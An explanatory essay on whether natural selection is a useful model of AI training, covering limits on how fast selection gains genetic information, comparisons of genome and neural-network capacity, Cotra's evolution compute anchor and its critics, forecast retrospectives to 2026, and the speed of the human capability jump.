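Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had confused two senses of information. After rereading the essay, he withdrew most of his objection and called the argument much stronger than he had thought, but he noticed a loophole. Engineers protect data with error-correcting codes, which spread each piece of information over many symbols so that it can be recovered if one is damaged. A genome that used such a code could store far more than 10⁸ bits. Aaronson thought this unlikely in real biology, and Yudkowsky agreed that such codes had never evolved.

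Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check his result, and it didn't give the answer he expected. A commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information that selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸, that would allow 10¹⁶ bases, far more than the 3 × 10⁹ in the human genome. Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the essay and asked readers not to cite his calculation. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, he repeats that the simulations did not support his mathematics, though he still thought that evolution probably has some speed limit.

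The mistake was to infer from "one mutation, one death" that one death removes only one mutation. Suppose the animals in a population carry an average of 10,000 slightly harmful mutations each. If sex shuffles these at random, the number will vary by about 100 (the square root of 10,000) from one animal to the next. If the half with the most mutations then die, this one round of deaths lowers the average by about 80 mutations per animal.

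### What sexual recombination changes

David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, had found the same effect in 1999 while studying how fast a population gains information. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The fitter half of each generation's children become the next parents. When mutation is the only source of variety, the population gains about 1 bit per generation, much as Kimura and Worden had said. With sexual recombination, it gains roughly √G bits. If G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random, they have 5,000 good positions on average, give or take about 50, and the fitter half average around 5,040. Their children inherit new mixtures, which restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain a similar amount.

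For a genome with 10⁸ useful bits, √G is 10,000 bits per generation. Worden thinks this is absurd. He objects mainly to the assumption that the effects of genes on fitness simply add together. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and a complex organ needs all its parts to fit together. He argues that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, not a sum, so if one term is zero, fitness is zero.

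The zeros are a serious problem for MacKay's model, but multiplication alone isn't. If a hundred genes each multiply fitness by 1.01, the animal with the most good genes is still the fittest, so selection favors the same parents as it would if the effects were added. The model fails where a gene is useless or harmful without particular partners, as it often is in the early evolution of a complex organ. It works much better for a trait like height, which many genes each change a little. Worden also says he can think of no mechanism by which sex could speed up the spread of a new design. But the ten stages in his sense-organ example happen one after another, and recombination helps when selection can act on many genes at once.

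Part of the disagreement is about units. MacKay counted good positions, and Yudkowsky suspected in the comments that these were not bits of information in Kimura's sense. One way to settle this is to use the measure in Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. Watkins imagines a geneticist called Alice who is in prison and can communicate only by breeding fruit flies. She releases them, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The amount she can tell him is the amount of information that selection can put into a genome. If each of G positions is good with probability p, independently of the others, this is

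information = G × (1 − h(p)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability p. In the example with 10,000 positions, the first generation raises p from 0.5 to 0.504. The population has 40 more good positions but has gained only about half a bit. Yudkowsky's suspicion was right for that generation. By the time p has reached 0.75, though, one more generation adds about 35 good positions and some 55 bits. So recombination really can break the one-bit limit, given MacKay's assumptions.

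Watkins was mostly interested in how much information selection can maintain. Without sex, the limit is roughly log(N)/u, where u is the mutation rate. With sex, it grows as 1/u², as Wei Dai's program had suggested. With one error per thousand positions, a population of identical genomes can maintain about 700 bits, while a sexual population with very long genomes can maintain over 100,000. The sexual population does this by determining each position only weakly, so that good versions are just slightly more common than bad ones. Watkins describes such genomes as, in a sense, error-correcting codes, which is very close to the loophole that Aaronson had noticed and thought irrelevant to biology.

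### A more general limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on MacKay's assumption that effects add up. They compare evolution with selection to evolution without it, where only mutation and luck operate. The further selection shifts the odds of each outcome, the more information it has added. If it reliably fixes n particular DNA bases, for instance, it has added 2n bits. Their limit is

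gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is again the population size. In an asexual species k is 1, and in a sexual species where selection acts on the choice of both parents it is 2. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally the members of the population reproduce. It is the average of w log₂ w, where w is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If half the animals leave no offspring and the rest leave twice the average, C is 1 bit.

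Kimura and Worden had in effect taken C as the limit, and the new limit is higher by a factor of N, the population size. But selection gets near the higher limit only when it acts weakly on each gene, meaning that N × s is around 1 or less. Yudkowsky's example of a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 has N × s = 3,000, so it is a case of strong selection. Strong selection fixes a gene quickly, but most of C goes into speeding up the gene's spread rather than changing the final outcome. In the extreme case, selection gains only 1 bit for each unit of C, which is the old limit.

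Hledík and colleagues also simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each of which had a tiny effect. Selection needed only 0.0012 bits per generation to maintain 88 bits. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they shifted the trait far from where chance would have left it. Fitness in this simulation was a product of the genes' effects, so Worden's complaint about sums does not apply.

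They calculate that under their limit, selection in humans, with an effective population of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03, could add 600 bits per generation, or a tenth of the genome's capacity in a million generations. They add that this probably did not happen, because some selection was strong and therefore had a higher cost, and changing conditions would have undone some of the gains.

The one-bit limit is therefore a reasonable approximation for strong selection on a few genes, but it is not a general law. Yudkowsky's figure of 25 megabytes does not hold as a limit, though the true amount of information may not be much greater. Hledík and colleagues cite evidence that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection. That portion would hold at most about 110 megabytes, in addition to whatever is spread thinly over the rest. MacKay's result still holds as a description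 of what recombination can do in favourable conditions, and *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* cites it for the finding that recombination speeds up learning. In his 2022 defence, Worden answers MacKay but not the more general theorem, which had appeared a few weeks earlier.

None of this establishes how fast selection learned in practice. Yudkowsky's fallback position was that about 1 bit per generation fits the historical record, since nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. This is plausible, but it's a judgement about fossils and anatomy, not a theorem. The uncertainty matters especially for human intelligence. Worden argues that the human brain can contain very little new design, because its rapid growth took only about 2 million years, or 100,000 generations of 20 years each. If all the information gained went to the brain, that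 would allow 12.5 kilobytes at 1 bit per generation, or 7.5 megabytes at 600 bits.

### Genomes compared with trained networks

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection could learn a handful of bits per generation. They add that everything it learned had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive junk. They leave out the 25 megabytes, and for the mathematical bounds they refer readers to George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), one of two sources Yudkowsky had told readers to cite instead of his own figure. The 750 megabytes are a safe upper limit on what an ordinary DNA sequence can store. The "handful" is a reasonable guess, but they present it as the most that selection could learn, which the theory does not support.

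They contrast natural selection with gradient descent, which can store what it learns in every parameter of a network. One model they discuss, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times the capacity of the human genome.

This compares storage, though, and a network takes up just as much space before training, when its parameters are random and it has learned nothing. The information it has learned is harder to measure. The definition that Hledík and colleagues use for genomes suggests thinking of it as how far training has narrowed down the parameters compared with chance. Training the same network twice from different random starting points produces different parameters but similar behaviour, so the information learned must be smaller than the storage.

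The number of bits stored per parameter would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion. If training fixed just 1 bit per parameter, the model would have learned about 51 gigabytes, or 68 times the most that the genome could hold. To fall below the genome's 750 megabytes, it would have to retain less than 0.015 bits per parameter. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* makes a similar observation about parameter counts and suggests that developers may be packing more information into their models than DNA contains. One reader replied that networks have so many parameters only because dense layers are convenient to train, and that the "real" model inside is probably much smaller. That could well be true, but the real model would need to be dozens of times smaller to hold no more information than the genome.

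Counting parameters also overstates how much gradient descent learns per step. It may adjust 405 billion numbers after each batch, but given the state of the network beforehand, the adjustment can't carry more information than the text in the batch. Suppose a batch has a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and each carries about 2 bits of information that the network couldn't predict from the preceding text. Then the network can learn at most 2 million bits from the batch, and much of that will be noise. If it keeps one bit in a thousand, it learns 2,000 bits. Even with these rather pessimistic invented numbers, gradient descent gains more per step than 600 bits, a rate per generation that natural selection probably never reached, and each step takes only seconds or minutes.

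This advantage depends on what the network is learning from. Text provides a lot of information because every token is a separate prediction. When developers train a model by marking whole answers as passes or fails, each answer supplies at most 1 bit, however many pages of reasoning the model wrote to reach it. Gradient descent still adjusts every parameter, but with much less information. In this respect, it is more like natural selection than it is when the network learns to predict text. The book's supplement compares natural selection with training on batches of text, so it doesn't cover this case.

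Some bits are also more valuable than others. Yudkowsky and Soares note that selection can sometimes find deeper tricks than gradient descent, because it can change how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent sets the parameters of a design that engineers have fixed. One bit that changes how a whole brain grows may be worth more than thousands that record how people write about football. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the genome's limited capacity for information affected which motives humans ended up with. Still, evolution is clearly too weak a model of training on text in terms of information gained per step, and the gap is wide even though the one-bit limit does not hold.

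### Selection as a noisy gradient

Some people think evolution and gradient descent are mathematically almost the same, which seems odd if one learns so much faster than the other. Buckman notes that, under a few assumptions, the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. Evolution then moves, on average, in the direction that raises fitness fastest, just as gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces error fastest.

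A very simple model of selection shows why. Take a parent whose genome is a list of continuous numbers, x, with fitness f(x). It has two offspring, one identical to it and one with a tiny random change, ε. Only one survives to reproduce. The probability that it's the changed one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference in fitness between them, so the fitter offspring has the better chance. For small changes, d is about ε · ∇f(x), and the probability is about 1/2 + d/4. If mutations are equally likely in opposite directions, the 1/2 has no effect on average. If they also change each number independently, with variance v, the expected result is

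average change in x = (v / 4) ∇f(x)

This is the rule for gradient descent with the sign reversed, since the aim is to raise fitness and not to lower a loss.

Suppose a single gene has a value x, each mutation adds or subtracts 0.1, and fitness rises by 2 for each unit of x. An offspring that gains 0.1 survives with probability 0.55, and one that loses 0.1 survives with probability 0.45. Over a thousand generations, x goes up about 275 times, goes down about 225 times and otherwise stays the same, for a net gain of about 50 steps. Selection is climbing the gradient, but the climb might not be noticeable over only twenty generations.

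The noise gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. In a system with 405 billion adjustable numbers, only about one part in 640,000 of a random change points along the gradient, so a process that learns about the gradient by trying random changes needs a vast number of trials to estimate it well. Backpropagation, the method by which computers calculate the gradient of a neural network, gets the slope for every parameter in one forward pass and one backward pass. Buckman calls this "vastly more efficient" than natural selection. The correspondence is compatible with this difference in information per step, because natural selection follows the gradient only on average, through random changes, while backpropagation calculates it directly.

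Any further conclusions from the correspondence depend on its assumptions, and real populations violate all of them to some degree. The model assumes that fitness is a fixed function of the genome, but in nature it also depends on the climate, predators, and the behavior of the rest of the species. Real genomes are made of four discrete letters, change in length, and are more likely to mutate in some directions than in others. The model's population is only one or two individuals, which reproduce without sex. A version with a larger population works if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. Sex can be included only by assuming that genes eventually mix throughout the population, which rules out one species splitting into two.

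People who defend the comparison admit all this but think it still captures something important, since both processes take small, random steps that tend to go uphill. They point out that the methods developers use also depart from textbook gradient descent, for instance by adjusting the step size or building up momentum. Sceptics reply that "equivalence" is much too strong a word. The randomness in gradient descent comes from which examples are in a batch, and its pattern differs from that of mutation. They also argue that a population spread over a complicated landscape would soon split into groups climbing separate hills, whereas a network in training follows one path.

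The sceptics are right that this is not an equivalence in any ordinary mathematical sense. The defenders' more modest claim looks sound, and it gives some support to the missed-target argument's premise that natural selection and AI training both favour whatever works without building in a goal. It doesn't show that they produce similar minds, because natural selection changes genomes and training changes network parameters.

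A noisy search process can also achieve a lot if it makes enough attempts. In 2007, a reader of *Evolutions Are Stupid* replied to Yudkowsky's joke about a planner who waits through 768 rounds of testing for a 3% improvement, saying that the planner might be acting sensibly if each round takes few enough resources. Natural selection ran its trials on every organism that has ever lived, and the number of bits it gained per generation doesn't measure how much computation that much trial and error would take.

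## Compute estimates: how much search evolution needed

Natural selection is the only process that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch, so some forecasters think the computation that went into its search might roughly indicate how much AI developers will need. If they need anything close to that amount, human-level AI is a very long way off, however crude evolution's search was.

### Cotra's estimate

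Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate of this kind. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and she wanted to know when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation this might take with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems did between the first neurons and modern humans:

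10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each did 10⁴ operations per second, like a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that, by her figures, their nervous systems together do about as much computation as the brains of everyone alive today. People were much rarer for nearly all of history, so she thought nematodes better represented the long-run average.

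Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and she thought it could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the simplest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. But natural populations were probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and survival is a noisy test of ability. She left the figure unchanged and called this "an easy fudge".

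She used six anchors. Three assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on its performance.

| Anchor | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-like network with as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
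| Brain-like network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra got the 10% for evolution by subtraction. She thought there was about a 90% chance that developers using the methods of 2020 could train transformative AI with no more compute than evolution used, and about an 80% chance that one of the smaller anchors would be enough. The remaining 10% is the chance that training would take roughly as much compute as evolution did.

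One of her reasons for the 90% was that AI had already done well with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train, fewer than evolution used in a second. If developers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like small jellyfish.

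Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending, computer prices and improvements in algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Alexander thought the evolution figure was relevant only as an extreme upper bound, because the evolution of marsupials in Australia, for example, was surely not necessary for human intelligence.

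### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay is a dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters, some of them real people with invented lines. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. The computation needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders know about building one.
2. Evolution worked without any knowledge, by methods very unlike those of AI developers, so its bill is a single data point about a different kind of project.
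3. Developers' knowledge grows, so the computation they need falls. But nobody has a graph of that knowledge, or of how much computation each advance will save.
4. Conclusion: the computation that evolution used cannot tell anyone when AI will arrive.

Yudkowsky's example is an estimate he saw online in about 2006. Someone had added up the computation done by every brain before modern humans, got about 10⁴³ operations (Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure), and concluded that human-level AI was not coming any time soon. He says he thought at the time that the number was ridiculously large. He had not foreseen that developers would use gradient descent, but he expected somebody to find a method that needed less computation than rerunning evolution, which takes an enormous amount and appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind. The estimate was therefore much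 more likely to be too high than too low, which makes it a bad choice for the middle of a forecast.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about computation than about energy.

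The essay then argues that brains are inefficient, which would mean that counting all their operations overstates the useful work. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of operations at once to work quickly. Many slow processors cannot always imitate a fast chip, although a fast chip can imitate them by doing their work in sequence. Neurons are also noisy, so it takes many of them to do one precise calculation. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than physics requires. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an ancient enzyme that supplies cells with energy and may be close to 100% efficient. He concludes that the brain's software, which is much more recent, is less than 1% efficient.

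The energy comparison is the weakest part of this argument because the anchor is a number of operations, not an amount of energy. It is only indirect evidence, in that if biology wastes energy, it may waste operations too. The point about speed is more relevant, but even making AI software a hundred times as efficient as the brain would lower the anchor only from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁹. Yudkowsky's case therefore has to depend mostly on developers needing far less search than evolution did.

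One of the invented exchanges complicates the slow-designer argument. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive by about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. In the dialogue, he argues that evolution is stupid, so once people have as much computing power as evolution needed for a brain, they should be able to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning, supercomputers should already have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. He thinks the first human-level AI could need less hardware than a brain, or more. He believes evolution is a poor designer, but does not think this tells anyone when human-level AI will arrive.

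Yudkowsky's objection to these estimates is also in some tension with the missed-target argument. He writes that people building an AI are "just too dissimilar" to evolution building a brain for a computing estimate from one to apply to the other. Yet a few months later, in *AGI Ruin*, he drew a lesson about AI goals from evolution. He could reasonably reply that this lesson depends on fewer details, since it needs only one shared feature, that both processes reward outward success, while a computing estimate fails if the processes differ in any large use of computation. But the more he stresses their differences, the more argument he needs to show that this one feature is enough.

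### The anchor as an upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted a claim the report did not make. His earlier essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had argued that the anchors are most useful as limits. If a crude and expensive method would work, by the time developers can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that method or a cheaper one. The argument does not require knowing what the cheaper method is. Karnofsky thought it was reasonable to reject 10⁴³ as a median, but he found it hard to see how the number could be irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He suspected that the person who calculated it in 2006 may also have meant it as an upper bound.

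He also answered the point about 20 watts, saying he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, and if insect-like abilities had appeared at about the power level of insects. He thought something like this had happened with computation.

One reader replied that evolution and human research follow such different paths that you can't infer much about the computation one needs from the computation the other used. The reader accepted that a full simulation of evolution would set an upper bound, but thought it was too large to matter. The answer in the thread was that even the evolution anchor alone implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century in Cotra's model, because she expected computing to become much cheaper. The bound is therefore useful against someone who thinks human-level AI is several centuries away, but it doesn't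 settle whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is what most people in this argument disagreed about.

The bound also holds only if 10⁴¹ operations would be enough. They might not be if evolution was very lucky, or if the figure leaves out a large part of the computation needed.

### Whether evolution was lucky

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examined the problem of luck eight years before Cotra's report. Shulman was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, according to *[Link] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a forum post announcing the paper, so this work came from inside the MIRI tradition. Bostrom, a philosopher, was then at Oxford.

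Shulman and Bostrom discuss two arguments that start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The first is that if a blind process could do it, the problem cannot be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. This is close to the slow-designer argument, and they point out that it relies on a separate assumption about how good engineers are at solving problems. Someone confident enough in the engineers doesn't need the evidence from evolution. The second argument is that engineers could repeat evolution's search on a fast enough computer.

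Both arguments assume that evolution's success was not a fluke. But suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. If the universe is big enough, it will still evolve somewhere, and everyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where it did. They would see the same success if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

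How much evolution's success shows then depends on how people should reason about their own place in the universe, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom consider two rules:

- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist (or from some suitable group of them).
- Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories on which there are more of them.

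In a universe with a trillion living planets, there would be 100 billion civilisations if intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, and a million if it evolves on one in a million. If you start out thinking these two rates equally likely, the Self-Indication Assumption moves the odds to 100,000 to 1 in favour of the higher rate, because your own existence is 100,000 times more likely if intelligence is common. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the odds stay at 1 to 1, because every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet whichever rate is true.

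The Self-Indication Assumption therefore rescues the evolutionary arguments, but it does so before anyone has examined the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable. Another odd result is that if you give any probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, the assumption makes you certain of it. One reader of the forum post saw this as a reason to be careful with infinity rather than a flaw in the assumption.

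Anyone who uses the other rule needs evidence that the selection effect cannot have produced. Shulman and Bostrom look for it in convergent evolution, where lineages evolve similar abilities independently. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors took every step on the way to intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses have evolved large brains and can solve puzzles. Crows evolved their problem-solving abilities largely independently of apes. If getting that far from a simple nervous system took fantastic luck, we would expect only our own lineage to have done it.

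All these animals inherited their neurons from shared ancestors, so this evidence doesn't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve. Nor does it show how hard it was for human language and science to develop, since no other lineage has developed anything like them. Either step could have been extremely unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the Self-Indication Assumption, the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but rules out many particular ways this could be true. They think evolution's success should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

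If evolution was lucky to produce humans, the evolution anchor underestimates the computation a reliable search would need. If only one planet in a million evolves human-level intelligence, such a search might take a million times as many operations as the anchor, or 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of objections to Cotra's figure, lists an adjustment for this luck of up to a factor of a million.

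Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computation, using insects instead of worms. They counted 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail each neuron needs. The total for the year is between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, so Cotra's 10⁴¹ is towards the bottom of their range. They did not expect even a century of steady improvement in computers to supply the computing power needed by itself.

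But Shulman and Bostrom also thought engineers could run the search far more efficiently. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as immune defenses against parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Selection often doesn't favor intelligence, because a big brain uses a lot of energy and an animal that will probably die young has little time to learn. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save, and suggested it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With that much uncertainty, we can infer very little from evolution's total about how much computation a well-designed search would need.

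### The cost of a world

Cotra's figure covers only the animals' nervous systems. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objected that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world the animals live in, so that their nervous systems have something to respond to. Similarly, training a program to play Go requires keeping track of the board as well as running the program. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would need to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, while a planned £1.2 billion supercomputer would perform 6 × 10¹⁶ to simulate only the atmosphere.

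Cotra had considered this and thought that the environment would probably need little computation compared with the AI. Supplying text takes almost none, and a video game takes about as much as the programs that play it. A reader of Sempere's essay tried to check whether this could also hold for evolution. If the nervous systems use 10²⁵ operations per second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is about 10¹² operations per second for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, or roughly one high-end graphics card per square. The reader thought that was probably enough. But if each of the 10²¹ worms needs a detailed world of its own, each gets only a few thousand operations per second, and giving every worm a graphics card would multiply the computation needed by about ten million.

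The worms account for nearly all of the 10⁴¹ operations. The reader doubted that they mattered much, and that may be right. But if their surroundings are too unimportant to simulate properly, their nervous systems don't seem to belong in the total.

Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out that evolution got a physically realistic world "for free". They doubted that engineers would need one, and thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Nobody has shown what the simplest adequate environment would be, and Ahuja and Schmidt list a range from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁶⁰ operations for the anchor with an environment included. By contrast, when they re-estimated the animals' computation from its energy use, they got 1.79 × 10⁴⁰, less than a factor of six below Cotra's figure.

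So 10⁴¹ is a reasonable estimate, though necessarily a rough one, of what nervous systems computed during evolution, but it isn't a safe upper bound on the compute needed to repeat the process. This weakened the case of people who relied on it to show that human-level AI must arrive this century, but hardly mattered to anyone who expected developers to find a method that needs much less compute.

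### How the forecasts fared

By early 2026, Cotra's median of 2052 looked much too late. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, wrote in February that most forecasts now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and tried to work out what had gone wrong. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10⁴¹.)

Alexander mainly blames Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get the same result with less computation. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient. Computation itself grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute", which was 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected. Over six years, her forecast rate multiplies effective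 compute by about 2,200, and the actual rate multiplies it by 1.5 million.

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't aim directly at something nobody has built yet, as they can at a simple test. She warned that she had done very little research on this part of the model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image program had become an easy task. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

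Alexander thinks the anchors made little difference because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Removing every anchor except the brain-like network with a horizon of hours or days barely changes the result. He thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. But Yudkowsky had also expected developers to get there by some new approach, and had suspected that systems like GPT-3 would stop improving soon after reaching GPT-4's level. Alexander saw no such change of approach by February 2026, and the predictable gains from larger training runs had mostly continued.

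Critics of the retrospective think it is too lenient on Cotra's method. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the reasoning behind them is unsound, and these critics see a total made up almost entirely of nematodes as a sign of unsound reasoning. If an absurdly high estimate and an absurdly low one happen to cancel out, that is no reason to trust the rest. Since 2024, developers have also made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which adds computation when people use the model and not just during training. The critics count this as a new approach, while others reply that it was a one-off boost that soon becomes expensive and did little to change the longer trend.

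The critics are right that cancellation is a poor defence. On the larger dispute, the correction to Cotra's forecast supports each side on a different point. When algorithms become three times as efficient every year, developers' growing knowledge is reducing the computation they need. Yudkowsky said this would happen, and Cotra underestimated it. But he also said that nobody could graph it, and researchers have since measured it well enough to correct the forecast. The correction is only a weak test of the evolution anchor, because that anchor had so little influence on the median.

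### How far training runs are from the anchor

A more direct test is to compare the anchor with what developers actually spend. As of July 2026, the largest known training run in the records of Epoch AI, a research group, was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The distance from the evolution anchor is

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

or 200 trillion. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ operations per second, training Grok 4 took as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution.

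Developers may have trained larger models since then without publishing the figures. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest runs kept that pace after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the record at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or about eight minutes of evolution. Cotra's anchor also assumes the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, the same computation would achieve about 700 times as much, but it would still be some 30 billion times short of the anchor.

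According to Alexander, AI systems in early 2026 could already do many tasks that take people hours, and were close to doing some that take a day. Whether or not that counts as transformative, developers reached that point with a tiny fraction of the compute that evolution used. Evolution is therefore far too strong a benchmark for how much search AI developers need.

Language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, and who had thousands of years of other people's discoveries to draw on. Epoch's figures don't include the computation it took to produce that knowledge, so they don't show that evolution's search was unnecessary, or that someone starting from nothing could have done it in 50 seconds' worth of computation. Some of the reduction in computation comes from gradient descent learning more from each step than natural selection does, which fits the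 slow-designer argument. But some of it comes from not having to start from scratch, an advantage developers would have even if evolution had been an excellent designer.

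## The human record: how fast capabilities rose

Evolution's results arrived unevenly, which an estimate of its total computation doesn't show. Neurons are about 600 million years old, but the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about 6 million years ago, so whatever makes people better than chimpanzees at science appeared in the last 1% of that time. Farming began in the last 0.002%. MIRI writers have argued since 2008 that AI might also go from modest abilities to enormous ones with little warning. Their critics mostly accept the timing of the human jump but disagree about its cause, which determines whether to expect a similar jump in AI.

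### Small changes to an ape brain

In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligent creature. The Believer thinks that apes with language will eventually design complicated machines a thousand times faster than evolution can. The Skeptic finds this ridiculous, because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines, and the best these apes have made is a hand axe, which is far less impressive than a dividing cell. The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of these apes' genes, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even the Believer is far too cautious, predicting that a billion years from now brains might need only a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts.

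In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the Skeptic extrapolates sensibly from the past and gets the future completely wrong. Yudkowsky suspected that people who forecast AI from past growth were making the same mistake. The dialogue is a little unfair because he wrote it knowing the outcome. Without that knowledge, someone who predicted the same future for elephants would have sounded just as visionary.

The Believer has trouble explaining why chimpanzees will be left behind, suggesting that learning may compound over a long childhood or that chimpanzees may lack one crucial component. Yudkowsky took this up the next day in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which describes human brains as "effectively discontinuous" with those of chimpanzees. He guessed that one improvement had led to another. For example, apes that became better at modelling each other may have become better at modelling themselves.

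He was more cautious in December 2008, when he wrote that the human case only slightly supported the idea of a threshold in intelligence. A few million years is long enough for a lot of complex adaptation, so the jump could be the sum of many changes. Or hominids might have become more curious and used the brainpower they had in new ways. In that case, AI would not necessarily jump at the same point. He was more confident about a contrast in hardware. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in 5 million years, while a successful AI might be able to spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

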